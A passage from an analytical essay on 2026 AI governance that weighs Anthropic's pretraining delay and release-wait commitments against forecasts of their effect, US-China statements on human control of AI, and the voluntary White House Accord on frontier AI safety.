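*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Others thought Anthropic had offered far too little. Häggström (2026), who had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei was proposing to slow down to 85.

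### How much time the commitments buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI). Both also examined the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

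| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
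| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use any improvements its researchers have made since November, so the model should be better than one started on the original date. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

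The 14-day wait does not stop research either, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model lets them work 30% faster than the last. The work they do in 14 days with the old model would have taken about 10.8 days with the new one. Each wait therefore delays them by about 3.2 days, and the waits for five new models would delay them by about 16 days in total.

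The 37 days in Gould and Bostock is how long the 14-day wait delays superintelligence, not the effect of the pretraining delay. The figure is higher than Lifland's two and four weeks because superintelligence comes later in the model, after more new systems and so more waits.

Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waited and a close rival didn't, the rival might reach the milestone first, and the world would gain less time than Lifland estimates.

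### Seriousness or a gift to China

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not slow down enough alone. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

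*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view. Leavy argues that a country can win the AI race either by building the open-weight model that everyone else uses as a foundation or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would harm American chances of both. The tests and controls Amodei wants depend on someone staying in charge of a model and being able to withdraw it, which rules out open weights. Leavy cites Alibaba's Qwen, downloaded three billion times in six months, as a sign of China's lead in open-weight models.

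Lifland and Leavy agree that a real pause would require the United States to give something up. That sacrifice could make the pause a convincing signal, but only if China could check that no secret project continued.

Anthropic's commitments are small. A delay of 2 to 3 days gives China almost nothing and is weak evidence of American seriousness. In his essay, Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so Chinese officials could reasonably take the essay to mean that the race would go on. He seems to have been writing mainly for American lawmakers and for rival companies, which he hopes will copy Anthropic's safety practices.

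Leavy responded to the September essay before Anthropic announced the delay and the wait. Neither stops another American company from publishing weights, and Amazon released Ergo the day after the November essay. Leavy's concern about open models applies better to a law based on Amodei's plan than to anything Anthropic has done.

Open models have done little so far to reduce the effect of Anthropic's commitments. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier at release. If the whole closed frontier had been delayed by 42 days, an equally good open model would still have been 22 days behind. But OpenAI and Google continue to release models, so a closed rival is more likely than an open one to take any lead that Anthropic gives up. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers don't need an open substitute, because they have their own previous model.

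Slower progress on closed frontier models might slightly slow progress on open models too, because developers that use distillation would have to wait longer for a better model to learn from. They could still improve their models in other ways.

### What the United States and China said about human control

Anthropic could not reassure China on behalf of the American government, which held its own talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September. Amodei welcomed the channel and cited a White House fact sheet for it, so at least the American side put something in writing. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected calls for joint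 safety work with China within days of announcing an agreement with American AI companies.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes what each side said afterwards. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports a further claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

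| Statement | Who made it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries will have a channel for AI incidents | The White House, September | Fact sheet |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump, November | Public remark without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China, November | The Chinese account of the talks |
| People must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, November | Public remark, absent from every written statement released after the talks |

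Bessent's remark is the most specific about military use, but no agreed text supports it. "Human control" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a hundred targets with one click. Without a shared definition, each government could accuse the other of cheating or excuse its own conduct. Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 was much clearer, though it covered far fewer decisions. According to the White House's written account of their meeting, they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

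Neither government gave up anything by making the November statements, so the statements are weak evidence of what either will do. The talks may still be useful if they lead to something more precise.

None of the reported terms covers the publication of weights or datasets. That omission matters less for a promise about weapons, because an army that keeps such a promise gives up about as much with or without open models. A broader promise to keep AI "always under human control" is harder for two governments to fulfil when anyone can run a capable model privately. China's draft export controls could affect open releases much more directly than anything the two presidents said.

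Open models could make the incident channel more useful. If a criminal gang used a downloaded model to attack an American hospital, Chinese officials could quickly send technical evidence about who was responsible.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the two summits, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The two-page document is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It was a message from the companies to the American public and government, and China was not a party to it.

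Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control. Mascellino mentions no separate terms for open weights. Several signatories publish weights, and the Accord's general terms could cover their open models, but those terms would work much better before a model's release than after it, as the last two columns of this table illustrate.

| Layer | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
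|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on capabilities and alignment | The company can find dangerous abilities and change the model | It can monitor only copies on its own servers |
| An internal team that checks the controls | The team can get faults fixed | Users can ignore a corrected version |
| An outside auditor | The auditor can judge whether the tests were adequate | The auditor can repeat the tests, but cannot see private use |
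| A committee of the board | The committee can press for a delay | Nobody can reverse the release |

Opinions of the Accord were mixed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as largely a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treated it as confirmation that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation.

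The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Missed deadlines would be easy to notice, so the companies have some reason to meet them, but a company could still hire an undemanding auditor on time.

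Seventeen days before the Accord was signed, Amodei had asked for outside evaluators at every frontier company, and he later wrote that the Accord advocated similar steps. His essay may have helped, but other companies had also had embarrassing incidents during tests and had their own reasons to agree.

The Accord left out the leading Chinese open-weight developers, so an attacker can still use K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published 36 days after the signing.

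### What the three cases share

In each case, the strongest open models came from Chinese companies that the measure did not cover. Those companies could limit how long an American restriction or promise kept a capability scarce, but they had less effect on its credibility. The measures were weak signals mainly because the actors whose intentions mattered gave up little. Anthropic and its customers bore most of the immediate burden of the government's order, the pretraining delay was small compared with the changes that Lifland thinks safety requires, and the two presidents made no visible sacrifice.

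Three cases from six months can't establish how much open models weaken restraint in general. Anthropic was involved in all three, though in the third only as a signatory of the Accord. The June order ended four months before an open model matched Mythos 5, so it doesn't show what happens to a long restriction when a substitute appears. The estimates of Anthropic's delays also come from a model of events that have not happened yet.

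It is even harder to tell how the signals affected China. Chatham House, Lifland and Leavy are all Western observers, and Chinese officials may have reached different conclusions. The two governments may also have given each other private assurances that worked better than their public statements. Anthropic's commitments should be easier to judge in 2027, when its evaluators can report whether the company waited.
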